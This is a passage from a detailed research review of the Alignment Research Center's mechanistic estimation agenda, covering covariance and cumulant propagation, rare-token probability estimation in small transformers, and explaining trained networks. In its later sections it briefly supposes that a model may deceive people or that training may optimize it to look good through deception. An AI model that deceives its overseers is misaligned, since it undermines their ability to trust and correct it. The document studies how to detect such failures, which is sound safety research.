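Wright and colleagues tested covariance propagation on a trained convolutional network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This is a special case of matrix multiplication, so propagation needs no new formulas. Convolutional networks usually also have pooling layers, which summarize neighboring values. The method does not cover pooling, so Wright and colleagues replaced these layers with more convolutions.

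In each of 200 trials, they picked a test image, added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix, and calculated the mean and variance of each of the network's ten output scores. They divided the results from 75,000 sampled runs by the calculated ones. The average ratio for each score was between 0.999 and 1.001 for the means and between 1.001 and 1.009 for the variances. With the older method of Bibi and colleagues, the variance ratios were between 1.38 and 1.73, so it underestimated the variances.

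Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the sampled results. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, 75,000 runs give each variance to within about 0.5%, and the variance ratios varied between trials by 0.5% to 0.9%. Sampling would need about 25,000 runs to get a variance to within 0.9%. The calculation therefore seems quite accurate, and it was no less accurate on the trained network than on the random networks that Wright and colleagues also tested.

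They did not compare the calculation with sampling at equal compute, so it is unclear whether it beats sampling. The ratios for the means don't give even a rough answer, because the number of runs sampling needs to be as accurate also depends on the score's standard deviation. Suppose a score has a mean of 10 and the calculation is off by 0.1%, or 0.01. If the standard deviation is 1, sampling needs 10,000 runs to match that accuracy, but if it is 0.1, sampling needs only 100. The calculation could also take a lot of compute, since a single channel with one value per pixel has 784 neurons and a covariance matrix with more than 600,000 entries.

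The task is also easier than averaging over all images. The inputs in each trial cluster around one image. If the noise is small, most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the trial, so the network is nearly linear over those inputs.

*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer et al., 2022) describes the MNIST images of each digit by a mean and a covariance matrix and follows these through the layers of a trained network. Fischer and colleagues found that classification depends largely on how the layers transform means and covariances. This is encouraging for covariance propagation, because it suggests that the trained network makes little use of higher-order statistics. But the finding concerns how the network tells digits apart, so it is little guide to how much compute an accurate estimate of the average output would take.

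### How close is a trained network to a quadratic?

If trained networks were close to simple functions, their average outputs might be easy to calculate. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) measured how close an MLP with one hidden ReLU layer, which they trained on MNIST, was to linear and quadratic functions of the pixels. They fitted these functions to the network's outputs by minimizing mean squared error. The inputs came from a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. People find it difficult to tell samples from such a mixture apart from real digits.

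The best linear function has an exact formula that uses the covariance between each neuron's output and each pixel. This covariance equals the average slope of the activation function times the covariance between the neuron's input and the pixel. For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the neuron is on, which is also the factor used in covariance propagation.

The best quadratic function is much harder to calculate. The 784 pixels have 307,720 pairwise products, including squares, and the covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for independent standard Gaussian pixels, where most of the entries are zero, and refined it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The quadratic result therefore depends on these samples as well as on the weights.

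At the end of training, the quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear function's fit began to worsen sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic function's fit hardly changed. The linear function still captured much of what the network used. When Belrose and Rigg removed from every image the four directions, out of 784, to which the linear function responded most strongly, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. When they removed all ten directions that affect the linear function, accuracy fell close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

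The 95% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the best quadratic approximation to a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input explains about 97% of the variance. A network with more hidden layers applies many ReLUs in sequence, so a quadratic could fit its output much worse.

A good fit also doesn't imply a good estimate of the average. The best-fitting quadratic has the same average as the network by construction, however poorly it fits otherwise. Belrose and Rigg had to calculate the network's average output first to find the linear function's constant term, which they could do exactly because the network has only one hidden layer.

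A quadratic approximation might be more useful as a control variate for a deeper network. If it explained 95% of the variance, using it would reduce the sampling variance by a factor of 20. Its average would be easy to compute, since the average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs. Belrose and Rigg did not test this use. With 307,720 terms for each output, evaluating the quadratic could take more compute than running a small network.

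### Training on a calculated loss

An estimate calculated from the weights can also guide training. The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can lower it without any sampled inputs. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training.

Fischer and colleagues had already trained their classifiers in a similar way. When the loss is the squared difference between the outputs and a target, the average loss for a class is the squared distance from the mean output to the target, plus the sum of the output variances. For example, an output with a target of 1, a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.04 has an average loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

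Wu and colleagues tried mechanistic training on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher was a random MLP of width 16 and the student was an MLP of width 8, both with four hidden layers. For comparison, they also trained a student by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the loss from sampled inputs, using about the same number of FLOPs per step. Mechanistic training worked well but was slightly less efficient than SGD.

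They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Another possible reason is that the networks are narrow. For K = 2, a rough extrapolation from the measurements at width 256 suggests that sampling overtakes propagation at a depth of about 5 layers for width 8 and 7 layers for width 16. Both networks have four hidden layers, so they are close to those depths even before training. Testing wider networks would help separate the two explanations.

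Training also differs from estimation because it can exploit errors in the calculated loss. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower that loss, even if the true loss doesn't fall. The distillation result shows that this doesn't always ruin training, at least at this small scale.

Wright and colleagues used covariance propagation to train Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The loss includes an average over the possible weights. Covariance propagation calculates this average, whereas the usual method estimates it from samples, in this case ten. They used networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 neurons and nine small regression data sets. Covariance propagation gave a better average test score than sampling on six data sets, the same score on one, and a worse score on two. Many of the differences were small compared with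 the variation between random splits of the data.

This comparison used the same training routine for both methods, but not the same amount of compute. The calculation's running time grows as n³, where n is the width, while sampling's grows as n² times the number of samples. At width 50 with ten samples, the calculation would take very roughly five times as long as sampling. Sampling might have done better with 50 samples, which would make the running times roughly equal.

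### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested estimates of the probability of rare events on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. These language models take a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a score called a logit to each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary. The model outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate the probability that the model outputs a particular target token when the input is random.

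The researchers used eight input distributions, such as English words, Spanish words and random hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with 2³² runs. Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs per target. With so few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

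Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target token more likely, and multiply each hit by p/q, the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. If the true probability is one in a million and half of the new inputs are hits, the ratios for those hits average two in a million, which gives the right answer. The methods differ in how they construct q:

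- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token there would raise the target's logit, and favors the tokens that raise it most.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high logit. It can find combinations that ITGIS misses, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match.

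Their other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary random inputs. Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target's logit falls below the highest one and fits an adjusted Gaussian curve to this gap. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is more elaborate:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the final matrix, which turns them into logits.
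2. Rescale these activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Split each activation into a part along one direction, chosen because a short move that way produces the target token, and a part containing everything else.
4. Treat the two parts as independent and combine every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations.
5. Calculate the share of these that would produce the target token.

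QLD gets about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 runs, and sorting lets it count the successful ones without checking them all. If both parts contribute equally to an event of probability p, QLD needs only about 1/√p runs. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 runs instead of 100 million, or about 28,000 if one part contributes twice as much as the other.

### Which methods did better?

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

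| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess is used here in place of plain sampling. Importance sampling did best on all three models, and MHIS was the best method on the larger two. But the best result on the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, was still not very accurate. A method would get that loss if every estimate were 11 times too high. The constant guess's loss is equivalent to every estimate being about 36 times too high.

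Results also varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that match letters with words, such as "A for American", and 2.08 for hexadecimal characters. On Spanish words, ITGIS had a lower loss than MHIS, 1.66 against 2.19.

The comparison uses roughly equal compute for a single target, but it leaves out some of the work importance sampling requires. It needs gradients as well as ordinary runs, and MHIS also used an extra 32,768 runs to get its random walk started. Importance sampling also has to start again for every target, so it needs almost 17 million runs for 256 targets, whereas QLD can use the same 65,536 runs for all of them. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its accuracy improved for a while but leveled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the assumption of independence was the main source of error.

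Better samplers might increase the lead, since ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions more advanced methods that may have outperformed both ITGIS and MHIS. ARC did not implement them because it is more interested in extrapolation, which can work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. The paper's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of its probability.

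None of the four methods calculates a probability from the weights alone. QLD comes closest to ARC's approach because it presumes independence, but it still treats sampled activations as representative. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how cumulant propagation would perform on a transformer.

### A newer test with a different ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a new method and a new way of scoring on the same models and distributions. Their method is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of about one in a million can be split into 20 steps, each with a probability of one half.

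1. Fit a distribution to the model's final-layer activations and draw a population from it.
2. Score each activation by how far the target's logit is from overtaking the highest other logit.
3. Discard the lowest-scoring activations and record the share that remains.
4. Replace the discarded ones with copies of the survivors, and move the activations at random without letting any fall below the current threshold.
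5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target's logit is the highest, then multiply the recorded shares.

When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, as the Itakura–Saito loss does, QLD beat splitting. QLD tends to overestimate the rarest events, and such a score penalizes overestimates only lightly.

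QLD also looks better against importance sampling here than it did in Wu and Hilton's results. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and the Itakura–Saito loss of a zero estimate is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula, which replaced zeros with a small constant. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own loss is finite at zero, so they could score the estimates without adjusting them. Wu and Hilton's ranking fairly measures how much information each method's output contains, but Parulekar and Liu's is closer to what a user would experience.

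Splitting uses more compute than QLD in this comparison, because it has to move a population of activations through many levels for each target. The reference values for the smallest probabilities are also uncertain. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² runs, so its reference value has an error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this error small compared with the methods' own errors.

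The tuning experiments are also relevant to propagation. Fitting a Gaussian distribution to the activations, instead of one with heavier tails, made the median loss about five times higher. A few components of a transformer's activations are also far larger than the rest. In these trained transformers, the Gaussian assumption behind covariance propagation fails in the tails, which matter most for rare events, though the error in an ordinary average could be much smaller.

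## What would it take to handle any trained network?

The guarantees that Wu and colleagues proved for cumulant propagation rely on independent random weights. The random signs of these weights make most of the terms in the high-order cumulants cancel, so the low-order cumulants are the largest. After training, the weights depend on what the neurons compute, so the terms can add up instead of cancelling. ARC therefore expects specific higher-order cumulants to become much more important.

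### An interaction that covariances miss

Take three hidden neurons, each equal to 0 or 2 with equal probability, and suppose any two of them are independent. The next neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 5), which is 1 when all three equal 2 and 0 otherwise. The three means and variances are all 1 and the covariances are all 0, but the average output still depends on how the third neuron relates to the other two:

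| When h₃ equals 2 | κ(h₁, h₂, h₃) | True average | Covariance propagation | With the third-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When h₁ and h₂ agree | 1 | 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.185 |
| Independently of both | 0 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| When h₁ and h₂ differ | −1 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.028 |

Tracking third-order cumulants helps here, but training could link larger groups in the same way. If the tenth neuron in a group depends on whether an even or odd number of the other nine are on, any nine of the ten can be independent. In that case, no joint cumulant of fewer than ten neurons reveals the link. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, so an estimator can't check them all.

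Greater width doesn't solve the problem. For example, a layer could have 255 neurons, one for each nonempty subset of eight random input bits. Each neuron equals +1 if its subset contains an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. Every neuron then has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. A neuron in the next layer adds them up with weights of +1 or −1 and applies ReLU.

With random signs, the sum is roughly Gaussian and the average output is about 6.4, as covariance propagation predicts. If every weight is +1, the sum is 255 when all eight bits are zero and −1 otherwise, so the average output is 255/256, or about 1. Covariance propagation still gives 6.4. The third-order term is zero, and adding the fourth-order term gives about −60, which is impossible because a ReLU's output is never negative. Sampling still works, with a typical error of about 0.16 after 10,000 runs.

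The 255 neurons have the same joint distribution in both cases, and only the signs of the weights differ. When the signs are all equal, the third cumulant of the sum is about 100 times its typical size with random signs.

### Training as an induction

ARC's plan is structured like a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. The first case is the random network before training. The inductive step is an algorithm that updates some advice after every gradient step, so that the advice always specifies which deviations from a Gaussian the estimator should track. In the example with 255 neurons, the advice would have to record that the signs were becoming equal.

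According to Winer, ARC hopes to monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights, turn that structure into advice, and use the advice to estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Researchers would then train the model to lower the estimate. Even the first case, random networks, is unfinished, because ARC's methods for them break down as depth grows.

Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, was more specific in a 2026 comment on an earlier critique of the agenda. He wrote that a network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of about the same size, which would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would work out as its compute budget allowed.

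### The "train and explain" principle

The basic matching sampling principle says only that good advice exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds that an algorithm can produce the advice during training. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters T(s). The seed covers both the initial weights and the random choice of data at each step. For every architecture M, the principle asserts that there is a mechanistic estimator G such that every T has an explaining algorithm A, which turns the same seed into advice A(s), with

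Time(A) ≤ O(Time(T)).

For every tolerance ε, G must run in time O(Time(M)/ε²), and its error must satisfy

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

As before, c is a random context and x is the random input. The error is now an average over both training runs and contexts, so the estimator may do badly on an occasional network.

The time limit on A would make the principle practical. If explaining takes as long as training, the total compute doubles, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. If neither algorithm has a time limit, T can pick the worst possible parameters, A can pick the best possible advice, and the statement reduces to the basic principle. For a random network, T only draws random numbers, so A has no time to compute anything useful and the advice can be empty. The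 half-space and random-formula problems that ARC has worked on also have no learned parameters, so progress on them doesn't test whether A can find useful advice.

The estimator must work for every training algorithm, but A may differ for each one. The principle therefore doesn't imply a general recipe for building explainers, and ARC would still have to find explainers for the training methods that AI developers use.

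### Structure, randomness and compression

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, and a random part. They borrow the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness in prime numbers. An estimator could then handle the structured part explicitly and apply the methods for random networks to the rest.

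One way to supply the structured part is to describe a probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. This description also compresses the weights. In the earlier example, a few words are enough to describe 255 identical signs, but a random list of signs has no description much shorter than 255 bits. The short description also leads directly to the right average, because it identifies the input that makes all 255 terms agree.

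ARC's post *Competing with sampling* outlines how this could work when the parameters θ encode a program:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that has no efficient compression.
2. Let the advice be a much shorter program that rebuilds θ in time proportional to θ's length and then runs it.
3. Check that the short program really does rebuild θ, then apply the estimator to the short program.

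The two programs compute the same function, so they have the same average output. If the short program can't be compressed further, the estimator from step 1 works on it. ARC hopes that a method for random parameters would extend to all incompressible ones, since any structure that made its estimates wrong would also permit a shorter description. ARC isn't sure that an algorithm could learn the compression alongside the weights.

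If the approach works, solving the random case for an architecture that can express any program, such as a recurrent network, would be a major step. Winer is less keen on recurrent networks, according to comments posted under the name Mikewins. At large width, random recurrent networks are still jointly Gaussian, like random MLPs, whereas trained networks are not. Researchers would have to deal with that difference sooner if they studied random Boolean circuits or narrow MLPs.

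The speed requirement in step 2 matters because a short program can be very slow. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A very short program can rebuild its weights exactly from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but only by repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

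ARC doesn't think the compression idea works as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a training process tries about a trillion sets of weights and keeps one that a one-way function maps to an output starting with 40 zeros. If the network first computes this function on its weights and then uses only that output, the 40 zeros can strongly affect its behavior. But the weights themselves look random, and no fast program rebuilds them from a shorter description. The useful advice for an estimator is that the function's output starts with 40 zeros, which compresses an intermediate result instead of the weights.

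### A network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights concerns a network with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first-layer weights W are random, and gradient descent trains the second-layer weights v. The network computes the sum f(x) = v·φ(Wx), where φ is the hidden layer's activation function, and then applies a final activation function to f(x).

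The average of f(x) has an exact formula, as for any network with one hidden layer. The average after the final activation function is harder to estimate because it depends on the whole distribution of f(x). Cumulant propagation would keep the low-order cumulants of the hidden layer, but for a badly chosen v, higher-order cumulants may be larger.

ARC instead writes f as a Hermite expansion in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, a table with d indices and n₀ᵈ entries, so degree 1 gives a list and degree 2 gives a matrix. The cumulants of f(x) are sums over all the ways of linking copies of these tensors through shared indices. Each arrangement is called a tensor network.

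For example, let f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ with independent standard Gaussian inputs. Up to a constant factor, its only coefficient tensor is a 3-by-3 matrix A with 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else. Linking two copies of A in a ring gives the variance,

2 × Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼAⱼᵢ = 3,

and linking three gives the third cumulant,

8 × Σᵢⱼₖ AᵢⱼAⱼₖAₖᵢ = 6.

The three products in f are uncorrelated with each other, so their covariances give no hint of the third cumulant.

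This leaves the estimator with two tasks. The first is to obtain the tensors, which ARC supplies as advice. The advice is allowed to be about as long as v, which has n₁ entries. With 100 inputs, the degree-3 tensor has a million entries, so the advice can hold the tensors of degrees 1 to 3 if the hidden layer has a few million neurons. ARC finds that the advice can hold every tensor the estimator needs as long as the competing sampler uses fewer than n₁ runs. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent.

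The second task, adding up the tensor networks, was unsolved when ARC described this work in November 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the infinite sum by brute force. Otherwise, it has to identify negligible networks and drop them early. A network can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which measures how much the tensor can stretch a vector. For instance, if A is a 100-by-100 matrix that stretches no vector by more than a factor of 0.1, the ring of ten copies of A is at most 100 × 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻⁸. ARC hopes to abandon a calculation as soon as an intermediate tensor is this small.

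ARC reported substantial partial progress but warned that the finished algorithm might be too complicated to beat sampling in practice. Winer adds in comments that many series of this kind never converge, which becomes a problem at large compute budgets. Even a complete solution would not cover deeper networks or networks with a trained first layer.

### Should trained networks come first?

In Winer's view, whether trained networks are harder than random ones depends on whether each network can have its own method or one method must handle them all. Each simple trained network, such as those in *AlgZoo*, may have a method that works about as easily as one for a random MLP, or even more easily. A single method for every trained network must be strictly harder to find than one for random networks, because untrained networks are a limiting case of trained ones. ARC's hand analysis of *AlgZoo*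 gives only limited support to the optimism about individual networks, since it succeeded at 10 and 32 parameters but failed at 432.

Several people who commented on the contest announcement wanted trained networks included. One entrant thought different techniques would do well on them, and another commenter doubted that the errors left over in a trained network would look Gaussian. ARC staff replied that entrants could use a lot of compute in advance to fit a predictor to the organizers' chosen distribution of trained networks, and that it would be hard for mechanistic methods to beat that predictor. This concern is reasonable, because the best sampling-free entries already gained a lot from constants and corrections fitted to random networks.

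The staff also argued for starting with random networks in research generally, because they think a trained network contains all the mess of a random one, with structure added on top. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behavior but then find that many small, messy effects take over, so they can't tell whether they have understood the important part. A method that already handled the mess would let them focus on each new structure as training adds it. If no such method exists, ARC wants to find out early and give up.

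This is a good argument for studying random networks, but it doesn't show that the advice can be updated step by step. ARC staff described their evidence that it can as examples where the principle seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. A much simpler experiment would be to measure the error of cumulant propagation at successive points in training, which would show how soon the method needs advice.

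### Can anyone find the explanations?

Hardness results in computer science don't directly refute the principle, because sampling fails on the same problems. Suppose a logical formula with 50 variables is true for exactly one assignment. Sampling is no better than guessing zero until it has used about 2⁵⁰ runs, which is enough time to try every assignment. The principle therefore doesn't require an estimator to discover quickly that the formula has a solution.

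Scrambled programs already rule out a general method for finding advice that looks only at finished weights. Watching training avoids this obstacle, because even if T scrambles its own result, the explainer has the same seed and can see the program before it is scrambled. But seeing every step doesn't guarantee that the explainer can work out what matters within a constant multiple of the training time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Christiano still gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

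David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is more pessimistic. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. An explainer rewarded for tidy explanations might use its compute to rediscover gravity and never get to explaining why the model deceives people. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the critique to readers who want to understand the objections.

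Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan is now to explain all of the structure a model has learned, rather than to choose what to explain. This includes facts that ARC might once have accepted without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. An estimator should predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. This makes the goal clearer and failure easier to recognize, but Christiano acknowledges it also makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

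### Inputs known only as data

Every result so far assumes that a formula describes the inputs. For a deployed language model, researchers have only examples of what people type, and no analysis of the weights can determine how often people make a particular request, such as asking for help with homework. Wu and colleagues list handling such inputs as an open problem.

Winer accepts learning about the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model remains mechanistic. The reason is that training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, possibly by deceiving them, while nothing has optimized the outside world in that way. In a simple case, x is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and T samples are available. An estimator can use the samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of f under the resulting Gaussian. If the true mean is 0, the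 squared errors are approximately:

| Function | Averaging f over the samples | Estimating the mean first |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.341/T | 0.25/T |
| 1 if x exceeds 3, otherwise 0 | 0.00135/T | 0.00002/T |

Both errors shrink at the same rate, but for the rare event the second method is almost 70 times better. The gain comes from assuming that x is Gaussian, and the method depends on that being true.

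To handle realistic inputs, one could analyze the network together with a generative model that turns random noise into text or images. A commenter on Matolcsi's post objects that this only moves the problem to the generator, which someone has to train on real data and then explain too.

Matolcsi also doubts that there is a clear line between facts about the data and behavior that needs explaining. A model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about its data. But accepting "the model behaves nicely when asked" as another fact about the data would leave that behavior unexplained. Christiano's answer is to prefer simple facts. The link between the two names takes very few parameters to record, while the claim about nice behavior is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC hasn't tested this yet, and Winer says it has spent very little time on the problem of real data.

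### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC had also hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a property that a computer could check. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports the outcome. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its total over all N is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make its total squared error over all budgets finite, which would be a logarithmic speedup. Researchers or AI systems could then have looked for mechanistic estimators by searching for any estimator with a finite total.

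ARC found estimators that achieve the speedup for several problems, including random logical formulas and sums over random tensors. It also found one for the output covariance of a chain of linear operations, which works even in the worst case. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, and ARC verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up values of a random function. The main version, which concerns computing time, is very likely false too.

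The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only an estimator as good as sampling. Hilton and colleagues say it slightly lowers their confidence in ARC's agenda. The speedup would have been an imperfect test because quasi-Monte Carlo often achieves it without being mechanistic. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now considers that a strategic mistake, because AI systems would probably soon be able to settle such a formal problem. It has shifted effort toward conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.
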